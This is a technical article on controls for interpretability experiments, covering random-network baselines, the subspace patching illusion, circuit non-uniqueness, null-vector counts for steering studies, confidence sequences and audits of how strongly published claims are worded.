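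- For the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160M, the final layers passed, at about 25 standard deviations above the random networks.

The sentiment result means that at every layer, at least one of the 20 random networks did as well as the trained one. This is only weak evidence that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. Each probe had 768 inputs and about 900 training sentences, so it may have overfitted badly enough to hide a real difference. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers.

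In the third experiment, the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 12% of the variation in the places' coordinates. If the embeddings had been randomised too, researchers would have credited this 12% to the model as a whole and could not have told whether the later layers added anything. Researchers therefore need to decide what to randomise.

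| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What beating the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | The architecture and the text | That the procedure does as well without any training |
| All layers, but not the embeddings | The learned vector for each token | That the embeddings alone explain the result |
| One layer | The rest of the trained model | That the procedure succeeds whatever this layer has learned |
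| The orientation of the activations, by a random rotation | All distances and angles between activations | That the result is unrelated to particular neurons |
| Nothing, but the network is an early training checkpoint | The architecture and what the model learned early on | That the result appears before the model can do the task |

Some controls are useless for some methods. For example, rotating the activations makes no difference to a standard linear probe, because the probe can learn weights that are rotated to match. Rotation is therefore a suitable control for claims about individual neurons, but not for claims about directions.

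*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the untrained network a low bar. A trained model differs from a random one in many ways, and any of them could raise a probe's score. For example, a model that had learned to recognise film genres might beat random networks at predicting sentiment because horror films get worse reviews.

### Structure that needs no training

Sparse autoencoders show more clearly what random networks retain. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a very large set. Researchers call these directions latents and hope that each one stands for a concept. To check this at scale, they have a language model describe the texts that activate a latent, then test whether the description predicts which words in other texts activate it.

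*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each model: one with its original weights before training, one with all weights redrawn at the trained model's scale, and one with everything except the embeddings redrawn. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 latents. In the largest model, the scores of these descriptions overlapped between the trained and random versions.

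A further control shows that this test can give low scores. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice, the scores fell to near chance. So the random networks scored well because each word kept a consistent vector. In the largest model, the autoencoder had about 260,000 latents for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, enough for several latents per token. One latent in an untrained model responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Such latents are easy to describe, but they indicate only the current input word.

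To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Here *p_t* is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t*. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy *H* of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and good descriptions. In random models, entropy stayed low. The trained and random models therefore differed in a way that the usual score did not reflect.

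In the smallest Pythia models, however, random versions scored lower than trained ones, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear gap between the two. Another study found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because its concepts often correspond to rare words, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare or tied to a single symbol.

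Patching also gives some results that do not depend on training. In the task with the two names, restoring the residual stream at the changed word before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean one, so the patching score is exactly 1 in any network, even a random one. Restoring it at the final token after the last layer also gives exactly 1, because the logits depend on nothing else. Evidence of something learned can therefore come only from the route the information takes between these two points.

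A random network can also be a useful part of a working one. Zhong and Andreas found in 2024 that transformers could learn algorithmic tasks when only the embeddings were trained and all other weights stayed random. A component that matches a random network may therefore still have a function, but one that did not require training.

### A search that does the work itself

Many methods search for the direction that best supports a hypothesis instead of testing a fixed one. In causal abstraction, the hypothesis is an algorithm, and the researcher checks whether some part of the network plays the role of each variable in it. For the two names, the algorithm might have one variable that records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA.

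1. An alignment map translates the activation at some layer into a new set of coordinates, a few of which should hold the variable.
2. The researcher runs the network on two prompts and copies those few coordinates from one run to the other.
3. The map's inverse translates the result back into an activation, and the network finishes its computation.
4. The researcher checks whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce if its variable were swapped in the same way.

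The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the map to maximize it. Standard DAS allows only rotations and reflections, which assumes that the network stores the variable along a direction or in a flat subspace.

The definition of causal abstraction does not require this limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without it, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs leave different activations at every layer, that each layer has some activation leading to each possible output, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps.

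A sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, computes the value of the algorithm's variable for that input, and stores that value in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the map's inverse returns an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep inputs distinguishable and be able to produce every output.

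Sutter and colleagues then showed that training can find such maps in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. In a small random network, a flexible map reached over 80% on a yes-or-no task about whether pairs of inputs are equal. On the task with the two names, it reached 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest of these began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training.

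Limiting the search made the result depend on the model again. With linear maps, accuracy on the two names rose roughly as the model's own ability did and came close to 100% only after full training. Moderately flexible maps reached perfect accuracy partway through training. A researcher could therefore report how complex a map must be to succeed in the trained network and in random ones. If both need equally complex maps, the alignment is not evidence of a learned algorithm.

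Even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that these maps may also learn part of the task. They have no principled rule for how flexible a map should be. A network could store a variable in a curved or tangled form that a linear map would miss, so a strict limit risks rejecting real mechanisms.

Changing the test data also helps. The perfect scores came from held-out prompts whose names had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low because the flexible map had learned how to handle particular names.

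### A direction that creates its own pathway

New names and a linear search would not have prevented the error that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found in subspace patching. This method replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If *v* is a direction of length 1, patching activation *a* with a donor activation *a′* gives

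$$a_{\text{patched}}=a+\left[v\cdot(a'-a)\right]v$$

For a small change, or in a linear network, the effect on the output is

$$\text{effect}(v)=(v\cdot\delta)(v\cdot g)$$

where δ is the difference *a′* − *a*, and *g* is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. The direction must therefore differ between the prompts, so that *v*·δ is not zero, and it must influence the output, so that *v*·*g* is not zero. A real mechanism has both properties, but a direction can also take each property from a different source.

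Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input, *x*. It has three hidden units with activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first tracks the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero. When the input changes by 1, the activations change by δ = (1, 0, 1). The output's gradient with respect to the hidden units is *g* = (0, 2, 1).

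| Direction patched | *v*·δ | *v*·*g* | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit (ignored) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second unit (dormant) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third unit (carries the signal) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First and second units combined equally | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |

Suppose the input is 3 and the donor's input is 5. The hidden units start at (3, 0, 3). Patching along the combined direction changes them to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the input with the donor's. The difference in the ignored unit has pushed the dormant unit to a value it never takes on real data.

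We can also calculate how well a search for the best direction will do. The largest possible effect is

$$\max_v\,(v\cdot\delta)(v\cdot g)=\frac{\delta\cdot g+\|\delta\|\,\|g\|}{2}$$

The first term, δ·*g*, is the effect of patching the whole component. If the component contributes nothing, this term is zero, but the best direction still has an effect of half of ‖δ‖‖*g*‖. The search can therefore succeed in any component whose activations differ between the prompts and could influence the output if changed in the right direction.

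Comparing the direction the search finds with random directions would not reveal the problem. When δ and *g* are perpendicular, the effects of random directions in *d* dimensions average zero, with a standard deviation of about ‖δ‖‖*g*‖/*d*. In an MLP with 3,072 hidden units, the best direction's effect would be about 1,500 standard deviations above that average, even though the component does nothing. A fair control has to repeat the search in a network or layer where the claimed mechanism cannot exist.

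### The illusion in GPT-2

In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations, and an output matrix *W* turns them into the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on anything downstream. This gives a test for the illusion. The researcher splits the direction into two perpendicular parts,

$$v=v_{\text{null}}+v_{\text{row}},\qquad Wv_{\text{null}}=0$$

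and patches along *v*_row alone. If the direction carries a real signal, removing the ignored part should make little difference.

Makelov and colleagues tried this on the two names, using pairs of prompts that differed only in which name came first. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to avoid copying that name. Patching the position should therefore make the model favour the wrong name. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant, and another in the residual stream just after it.

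| What the researchers patched | Share of the right name's lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

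A share of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average. Patching the MLP direction removed nearly half of the right name's lead, but most of this effect vanished without the part of the direction that the model ignores. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the lead. Overfitting does not explain the result, because the test prompts used new names, objects, places and templates.

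When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the first. This untrained-network control for a single layer is the best evidence that the first direction did not depend on anything the layer had learned.

The residual-stream direction is their example of a success. Every part of the residual stream matters to some later component, so they defined the ignored part as whatever the three main name movers cannot read. Removing that part from the direction made little difference. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient of the name movers' attention, which they calculated separately, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads known to signal position also wrote to it. The evidence is convincing because it does not come only from the effect that DAS was trained to maximise.

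Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching single directions in its MLPs made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They also showed that such a patch is closely related to a popular fact-editing method that makes a small change to an MLP's output matrix. These edits had puzzled other researchers by working even in layers that did not seem to store the fact. The illusion could explain this, since an edit can open a new pathway without changing an existing memory.

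### Is it really an illusion?

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, replied in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions.

The small copying network supports their first point. Suppose we describe its hidden layer with new axes that include the combined direction. The activation along that axis is 0.71*x* and its output weight is 1.41, so that axis carries the whole signal from input to output. We can then choose the other two axes so that one is ignored and the other is dormant. Mathematically, the original third unit is no more real than the combined direction.

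Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, and answer that in a transformer, such a change of axes would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. The argument therefore depends on treating components as meaningful units. They also consider whether the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one. They find this unlikely because similar directions should exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained cancelling signals.

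The random-weight result favours their interpretation for the MLP in GPT-2 small. A search that succeeds just as well in a layer with random weights cannot show what the trained layer does, whether or not we call the direction an illusion. The decomposition alone is less decisive, because a real signal could lie partly in dimensions that the output ignores, and removing that part would then weaken the patch. A large drop in the patch's effect is a reason to run further tests, such as patching the whole component and repeating the search with random weights.

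### More than one explanation can be right

An explanation can outperform an untrained-network control without being unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of the earlier case, where either of two components is enough to produce the output. Nodes A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1.

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit by setting every node outside it to 0. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so do a circuit containing only B and one containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but gives no reason to choose A over B, because they play identical roles. A researcher who happened to test A first could report a perfect, minimal circuit and miss half of the system. Testing more prompts would not help, because all three circuits give the correct output on every input.

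Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 does help. The real system then outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0, which rules it out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues studied the problem in real networks small enough to search exhaustively for possible explanations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, and many remained after they required circuits to be both accurate and minimal. They had the same problem when they started from an algorithm and looked for a matching part of the network. They also found multiple explanations for random networks.

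The number of possible circuits makes it less surprising that many of them can reproduce the same behaviour. Even a network with 20 connections has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible circuits. If one in 10,000 reproduced the behaviour, there would be about 100 that did. A language model has far more components, and researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish between the candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit the evidence, not just the one their method returned.

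## Which controls does each kind of claim need, and how many draws?

A control is worth running if, without it, the experiment could give the same result whether the claim is true or false. Which controls meet that condition depends on the claim, so few experiments need every control described so far. Most patching and steering results are meant to support one of six kinds of claim.

| Claim | Minimum control | What could otherwise explain the result |
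|---|---|---|
| This intervention changes behaviour | New prompts, scored once after every choice is final, with the unmodified model as baseline | Picking the best of many noisy results |
| This direction does it, and others don't | Many null vectors with equal off-target KL, including a family that keeps the structure of the activations, plus the reversed vector | General disturbance |
| This component is needed | Removal with a stated replacement value, against many random sets from the same layers | Damage that removing anything would cause |
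| This vector carries concept X | A test where the concept and the likely confounds predict different answers, repeated in a second format | Answer letters, opening words, a habit of disagreeing |
| This is the mechanism | The same search on random weights, changes to several components at once, and rival explanations of equal size | A search that does the work itself, interactions, other circuits that fit |
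| The effect holds elsewhere | Whole groups of prompts held out, or the other condition actually changed | Quirks of one template or one state of the model |

Every claim needs the new prompts in the first row. A claim that an intervention changes behaviour needs no null vectors, because it is not about why the behaviour changes.

Many practical projects need only this. Suppose a company wants a model to flatter its users less and will judge a steering vector only by its results. The company doesn't need a random-vector control, because its vector would still work even if a random one worked equally well. For the same reason, it can skip tests of concepts and mechanisms. It does need prompts like those of its real users, a measure of side effects, and a comparison with simpler options such as an added instruction. It should also test prompts in which the user is right, since a model that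 contradicts those users is a worse product.

For a claim about one direction, the easiest control is the reversed vector, which takes one extra run and reveals any effect that doesn't depend on sign. Null vectors matter less for a claim about a concept, because a good mirrored test already rules out much of what they would. Such a test checks whether the model favours the truth both when the user is right and when the user is wrong, and general disturbance rarely produces that pattern.

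Showing that a component is not needed is harder than showing that it is, because backup heads or the choice of where to intervene can hide its contribution. Kadir and Sonntag hid the image from one set of visual heads and found a necessity score of 0.140 when they did so only at the question and answer options, but 0.000 when they did so only at the last token of the prompt. A researcher who tried only the last token would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't need those heads.

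The claim to have found the mechanism is the hardest to support because it implies most of the other claims and also that no rival explanation fits equally well. Controls can't establish this last part, since they rule out only the specific rivals they test.

### How many null draws?

With *B* null draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1). Holm's method compares the smallest of *m* p-values with α/*m*, where α is the overall threshold, so nothing can pass unless

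$$B \ge \frac{m}{\alpha}-1$$

| Tests corrected together | Minimum draws per test at α = 0.05 | Minimum draws per test at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 99 |
| 3 | 59 | 299 |
| 12 | 239 | 1,199 |
| 144 | 2,879 | 14,399 |

Kadir and Sonntag's 20 random head sets allow a p-value of 0.048 at best, so they were too few for 12 tests, while 250 were just enough. In an early screen of their sycophancy vector, Luo and colleagues drew 100 vectors from each of three families. The smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or 0.0297, so no vector could have met their threshold of 0.01. They used 320 draws per family in the final audit.

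They could have used fewer draws, because their claim required the vector to beat all three families. If the vector is really no better than one of the families, it has at most a 1% chance of passing against that family, and so at most a 1% chance of passing against all three. No correction is therefore needed when every test must pass, and 100 draws would have been enough, since they allow a p-value as low as 0.0099. The verdict would have been the same, because the uncorrected p-value against sign-randomised vectors was 0.0156. Correction is necessary when a researcher will report a pass against any one family as a finding.

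With the minimum number of draws, the real vector fails the first threshold if even one null vector beats it. Suppose one null vector in 1,000 would beat it. With 239 draws, the minimum for 12 tests, the real vector would fail 21% of the time. With 999 draws, it could still pass if up to three null vectors beat it, and would fail only about 2% of the time. The sycophancy audit had similar uncertainty. Four of 320 sign-randomised vectors beat the real one, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 3.2%, so another 320 draws might have reversed the result at the 1% level.

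For a sweep over 144 heads, comparing the best real head with the best head from each null run often takes less compute. This requires one test instead of 144, so 19 null runs are enough in principle.

When a researcher wants a list of heads and can accept a few wrong entries, it makes more sense to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of the list that is wrong, than the chance of any error. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured this rate when language models search for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as how often it draws orange cats. Without a correction, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false. Keeping half of the queries for testing and adding a correction lowered the rate to roughly the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer true patterns on average. The study does not cover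 patching, but a sweep over heads also tests many hypotheses, few of which are true.

### More draws or more prompts?

More null draws give a more precise estimate of where the real effect ranks among the null effects, while more test prompts make each of those effects less noisy, so neither can substitute for the other.

Suppose the true effects of random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and each vector's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 4 logits. With 100 prompts, each measured effect has a standard error of 0.4. The measured null effects then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.64, and their 95th percentile is about 1.05. A real vector with a true effect of 1.5 would exceed this about 87% of the time, if the errors are independent. Drawing 10,000 random vectors instead of 100 would hardly change that figure, but using 1,600 prompts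 instead of 100 would cut the standard error to 0.1 and lower the 95th percentile to 0.84, so the real vector would almost always exceed it.

Neither helps if the real vector's true effect is no larger than that of a typical random vector.

### What would a failed test have detected?

A failed test is evidence against a claim only if a real effect would probably have passed. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends reporting the minimum detectable effect with every negative result. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, this is roughly

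$$\text{MDE}\approx 2.49\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation across *n* independent prompts. If σ is 1 logit, 50 prompts can reliably detect an effect of 0.35 logits, while an effect of 0.1 would take about 620 prompts. The researcher can estimate σ in a pilot. If no affordable number of prompts would be enough, the paper advises against running the experiment, since a better measure is needed rather than a larger sample.

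The formula covers comparisons with zero. To find out what a comparison with null vectors can detect, Luo and colleagues built the artificial vectors described earlier. They took the gradient of the behaviour score and scaled it to length 1 as *ĝ*. They then mixed it with a random perpendicular direction *n̂*:

$$v(t)=\|v_{\text{CAA}}\|\left(t\,\hat g+\sqrt{1-t^2}\,\hat n\right)$$

The cosine between *v*(*t*) and the gradient is exactly *t*. The experiment used four vectors at each of seven values of *t*, all matched by off-target KL. A value of *t* counted as detected if at least three of its four vectors beat the 95th percentile of every null family. Only *t* = 0.20 met this criterion.

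The effect was 1.70 logits at *t* = 0.02, 2.50 at 0.05, 3.42 at 0.10 and 4.27 at 0.20. A tenfold increase in alignment raised the effect only 2.5 times, so a vector whose effect is close to the null effects can still be much better aligned than the null vectors.

Implanted vectors show only that a test can detect something that moves the score. Testing for a concept requires a positive control with a known concept, such as the vector that made models continue English text in French.

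In patching, researchers often use small transformers compiled from a program as positive controls because the right circuit is known, but these models can be too easy. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) checked 129 of them for interactions, where one component's effect depends on the state of the others, and found essentially none in 99. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do very well on these models and fail on a real one.

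### Intervals that allow repeated checking

Researchers often check a patching score after 100 prompts, check again after 500, and stop when the result seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval assumes one look at a sample size fixed in advance, so each extra look raises the chance of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts a statistical tool that avoids this problem.

The method starts by defining the estimand, the quantity that the experiment is meant to estimate:

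$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal D,\;I\sim\Pi}\left[Y(X,I)\right]$$

*X* is a prompt or pair of prompts from a stated population 𝒟, *I* is an intervention from a stated distribution Π, and *Y* is a score between 0 and 1. For patching, *Y* is the usual score clipped to [0, 1].

The choice of Π can determine the result. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a digit classifier and swapped some of the remaining activations between images. The reduced network matched the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

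A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain θ. The simplest version spreads the 5% error δ over every possible look. The interval after *n* prompts gets a share of 6δ/(π²*n*²), and these shares add up to δ. The half-width is then

$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(\pi^2n^2/3\delta\right)}{2n}}$$

This is 0.07 after 2,000 prompts, however consistent the scores are.

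A better version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value *m*, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the average score isn't *m*. If *m* is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The interval keeps every *m* for which the gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars. When scores vary little, the bets rule out wrong values quickly.

Asiaee applied both versions to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the two-name task in GPT-2 small.

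| Circuit | Average score | Prompts needed to show at least 0.90, simple version | Same, betting version | Prompts needed to show at least 0.95, betting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | More than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | More than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

About 100 prompts are therefore enough to show that even the three-head circuit restores at least 90% of the behaviour, and checking the results as they arrive requires no statistical correction.

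These intervals account for sampling error, but the researcher must still choose the baseline. A patch that removed all preference between the names would score 0.5, and the method would certify that score. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 can also create an apparent effect. If a useless patch scores 0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, setting its negative scores to 0 raises the average to about 0.2. The remedy is to score the circuit and a random set of heads on the same prompts and build the confidence sequence for the difference, which the method allows. For a search over *K* candidates, Asiaee suggests giving each one an error probability of δ/*K*.

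### Does an effect survive when another component changes?

Suppose patching head B raises the logit difference by 0.5. A description of a circuit usually assumes that B would still add 0.5 if an earlier head, A, changed. Patching one head at a time generally can't test this, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*

Let *a* and *b* be the outputs of heads A and B, both 0 in the clean run, and suppose B copies A unless we intervene on B. Two possible mechanisms are *y* = *a* + *b* and *y* = *a* + *b* + *a*(*b* − *a*).

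| Experiment | *a* | *b* | Additive mechanism | Mechanism with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last experiment distinguishes the two mechanisms. Patching each head separately gives the same results for both, at any strength, because the extra term is zero whenever *a* = 0 or *b* = *a*.

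The problem grows with the number of components. A cubic polynomial in two variables has ten coefficients, and if the components depend on each other linearly, patching one at a time determines only seven combinations of those coefficients. With five components, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and patching determines 16 combinations, which leaves 71.4% undetermined.

Kadu and colleagues propose a direct test, the four-point contrast. If *u* and *v* are replacement outputs for A and B, and 0 stands for the clean output, then

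$$T_C=Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,v)+Y(0,0)$$

This is B's effect after A has changed minus B's effect before. It is 0 if the two effects add. In the example above with *u* = *v* = 1, it is 1 for the non-additive mechanism.

They applied it to the two-name circuit in GPT-2 small, where S-Inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They paired four S-Inhibition heads with three name movers and tested 256 combinations of replacement outputs for each pair on each prompt. The name mover's effect barely depended on the S-Inhibition head. In the median run, the root-mean-square shift over the 256 combinations was 2.62% of the name mover's average effect. Single combinations could shift the effect much more, and the largest shift in a run had a median of 17.4%.

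A replication on 24 new prompts from eight templates met both its size limits in every template, but the limits were fairly generous because the researchers set them after seeing the first results. A comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of the contrasts were too close to the numerical noise.

The experiment fixed the name mover's output, so it also did not test the main role of the S-Inhibition heads in the circuit, which is to change what the name movers write.

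Vaidyanathan and colleagues found much larger interactions in the same circuit when they changed the rest of the model at once. Restoring one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered it by only 0.29. The gap between these effects is the four-point contrast between the head and the rest of the model. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and lower it when it isn't.

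So a name mover's measured effect carries over well when one S-Inhibition head changes and the name mover's own output stays fixed, but not when the rest of the model changes. A full search for interactions in GPT-2 small would test 10,296 pairs of heads. Patching each head in both directions takes only 288 runs per pair of prompts and shows which heads depend heavily on the rest of the model, but not which other heads they depend on.

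### Fixing the plan in advance

Readers cannot tell from a result whether the researcher made every choice before looking at the test data. Preregistration, a dated record of the hypotheses, data and criteria, lets them check. Before their replication, Kadu and colleagues froze the prompts, the code and the decision rule, and recorded a digital fingerprint of each file. Their rule required every criterion to pass, and the comparison with early heads failed, so they still call the overall finding exploratory.

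A plan also makes it harder to drop failures quietly. Luo and colleagues list their failed and abandoned runs, including an earlier study in which both effects went in the wrong direction. But a plan doesn't prevent mistakes. Their first analysis of the free-form answers wrongly pooled prompts where the user was right with prompts where the user was wrong. They corrected this after seeing the output and disclosed the change.

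### A worked design for a sycophancy vector

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a vector makes an 8-billion-parameter model more truthful with mistaken users, and that the effect depends on the vector's direction. The claim concerns a direction and a concept, so the design needs null vectors and mirrored prompts. It does not need random networks or tests of individual heads.

| Data | Size | Purpose |
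|---|---|---|
| Construction set | 400 pairs, balanced for answer letter, opening word and whether the user is right | Build the vector and the null vectors, choose the layer |
| Neutral set | 64 unrelated prompts | Match off-target KL |
| Pilot set | 128 facts, each with a mistaken and a correct user | Estimate variation, test implanted vectors |
| Test set | 256 new facts in 32 new templates, each with a mistaken and a correct user | One final measurement |

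1. **Build the vector and choose the layer.** The researcher picks the layer where each pair's activation difference agrees best with the average of the others, without looking at behaviour. Luo and colleagues chose layers in a similar way for their positive controls. If the researcher instead picked the layer where the real vector steered best, every null vector would need its own search over layers.
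2. **Fix the strength.** All vectors get the same off-target KL, chosen so that answers to the neutral prompts stay fluent. No one tunes a coefficient on behaviour scores.
3. **Draw the null vectors.** The researcher draws 999 each from the isotropic, covariance-matched and sign-randomised families, and reports their cosines with the real vector. If most sign-randomised vectors are near copies of it, failing against that family will mean little.
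4. **Run the pilot.** Seven levels of implanted vectors, with four vectors each, face 99 draws from each family. If even the strongest implants fail, the researcher has to improve the test before opening the test set.
5. **Register the criteria.** The main score is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Averaging its change over mistaken and correct users cancels any general tendency to disagree and leaves the effect on truthfulness. This effect must be above zero and beat each null family at p < 0.05. All three families must lose, so no correction is needed. The score must also not fall by more than a set limit when the user is right.
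6. **Open the test set once.** The researcher scores the real vector, its reverse, the unsteered model and all 2,997 null vectors.

The pilot helps set a realistic limit on the fall for correct users. Suppose effects vary between facts with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, and facts in the same template share a fifth of that variation. The 256 facts are then equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and the minimum detectable effect is 0.36 logits. A harmless vector would pass only about 17% of the time if the limit were 0.1 logits, and about 87% of the time if it were 0.4.

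| Step | Vectors or settings | Prompts for each | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the vector | – | 800 texts in total | 800 |
| Match KL in the pilot, up to six tries each | 325 | 64 × 6 | 124,800 |
| Score the pilot | 325 | 256 | 83,200 |
| Match KL for the test, up to six tries each | 2,999 | 64 × 6 | 1,151,616 |
| Score the test | 3,000 | 512 | 1,536,000 |

The total is about 2.9 million forward passes, which take a little over three hours with 100-token prompts on a GPU that performs 400 trillion operations a second. There is little reason to use only 20 draws when the score comes from a single forward pass.

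Free-form answers take far more work to score because people have to read them. Luo and colleagues needed 4,104 ratings for 1,368 answers. In this design, three raters could judge the real vector, its reverse and the unsteered model on 100 facts with 1,800 ratings. Testing 99 null vectors as well would add 19,800 answers, which is practical only with an automatic judge that agrees with human raters. Without such a judge, the researcher can claim that the vector changes what the model writes, but the evidence that its direction matters would come only from the logit scores.

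## How often would published results survive these controls?

Nobody knows what share of published patching and steering results would survive the controls described so far. To find out, researchers would have to draw a random sample of papers and rerun each experiment with the controls its claim needs, and no such study seems to exist. No one seems to have even counted how many papers report a random baseline, a held-out test or a confidence interval. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, lists missing baselines, including comparisons with random activations, among the field's main evaluation problems and describes the problem as affecting many proposed methods.

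*NIPS* (2018), a systematic review of papers from a leading machine learning conference, found that only 3% of the eligible papers formally tested a new algorithm against a baseline and only 32% gave confidence intervals. The reviewed papers are older than almost all the work discussed here, and they concern the performance of algorithms rather than the inner workings of networks. These figures therefore can't replace a survey of patching and steering experiments like the one that found circular analyses in 42% of brain-imaging papers.

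The audits that do exist measure how strongly researchers word their claims, whether they state their assumptions, and whether their code runs.

### Wording and assumptions

Two position papers that argue for a change in how the field works include audits of published claims. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) coded 186 claims from 50 papers on a three-step scale taken from Judea Pearl's work on causality.

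1. Two things go together, as when a probe predicts a concept from activations.
2. Changing one thing changes another on average. Patching, ablation and steering can establish this.
3. A particular prompt would have had a different outcome under a different intervention. This step also includes claims that a mechanism is necessary, or that it is the only one.

Each claim received two ratings, one for its method and one for its wording. If researchers patched some heads and then wrote that the heads "perform" the task, or called them "the circuit", the wording was rated one step above the method.

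By this measure, 99 of the 185 claims with valid scores (53.5%) were worded more strongly than the method supports, and for 23 of them the gap was two steps. The average rate was 0.64 in the 16 papers on circuit discovery and 0.35 in the seven on applied work.

The main annotator was Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model working under human oversight. Joshi and colleagues then had seven models classify the same claims with a fixed prompt. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models, and was 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 this time. The choice of annotator therefore affects the result more than sampling error, which gives a 95% interval of 44% to 63%. The definitions are also inconsistent, because the codebook for annotators places "encodes" on the highest step, while their checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association.

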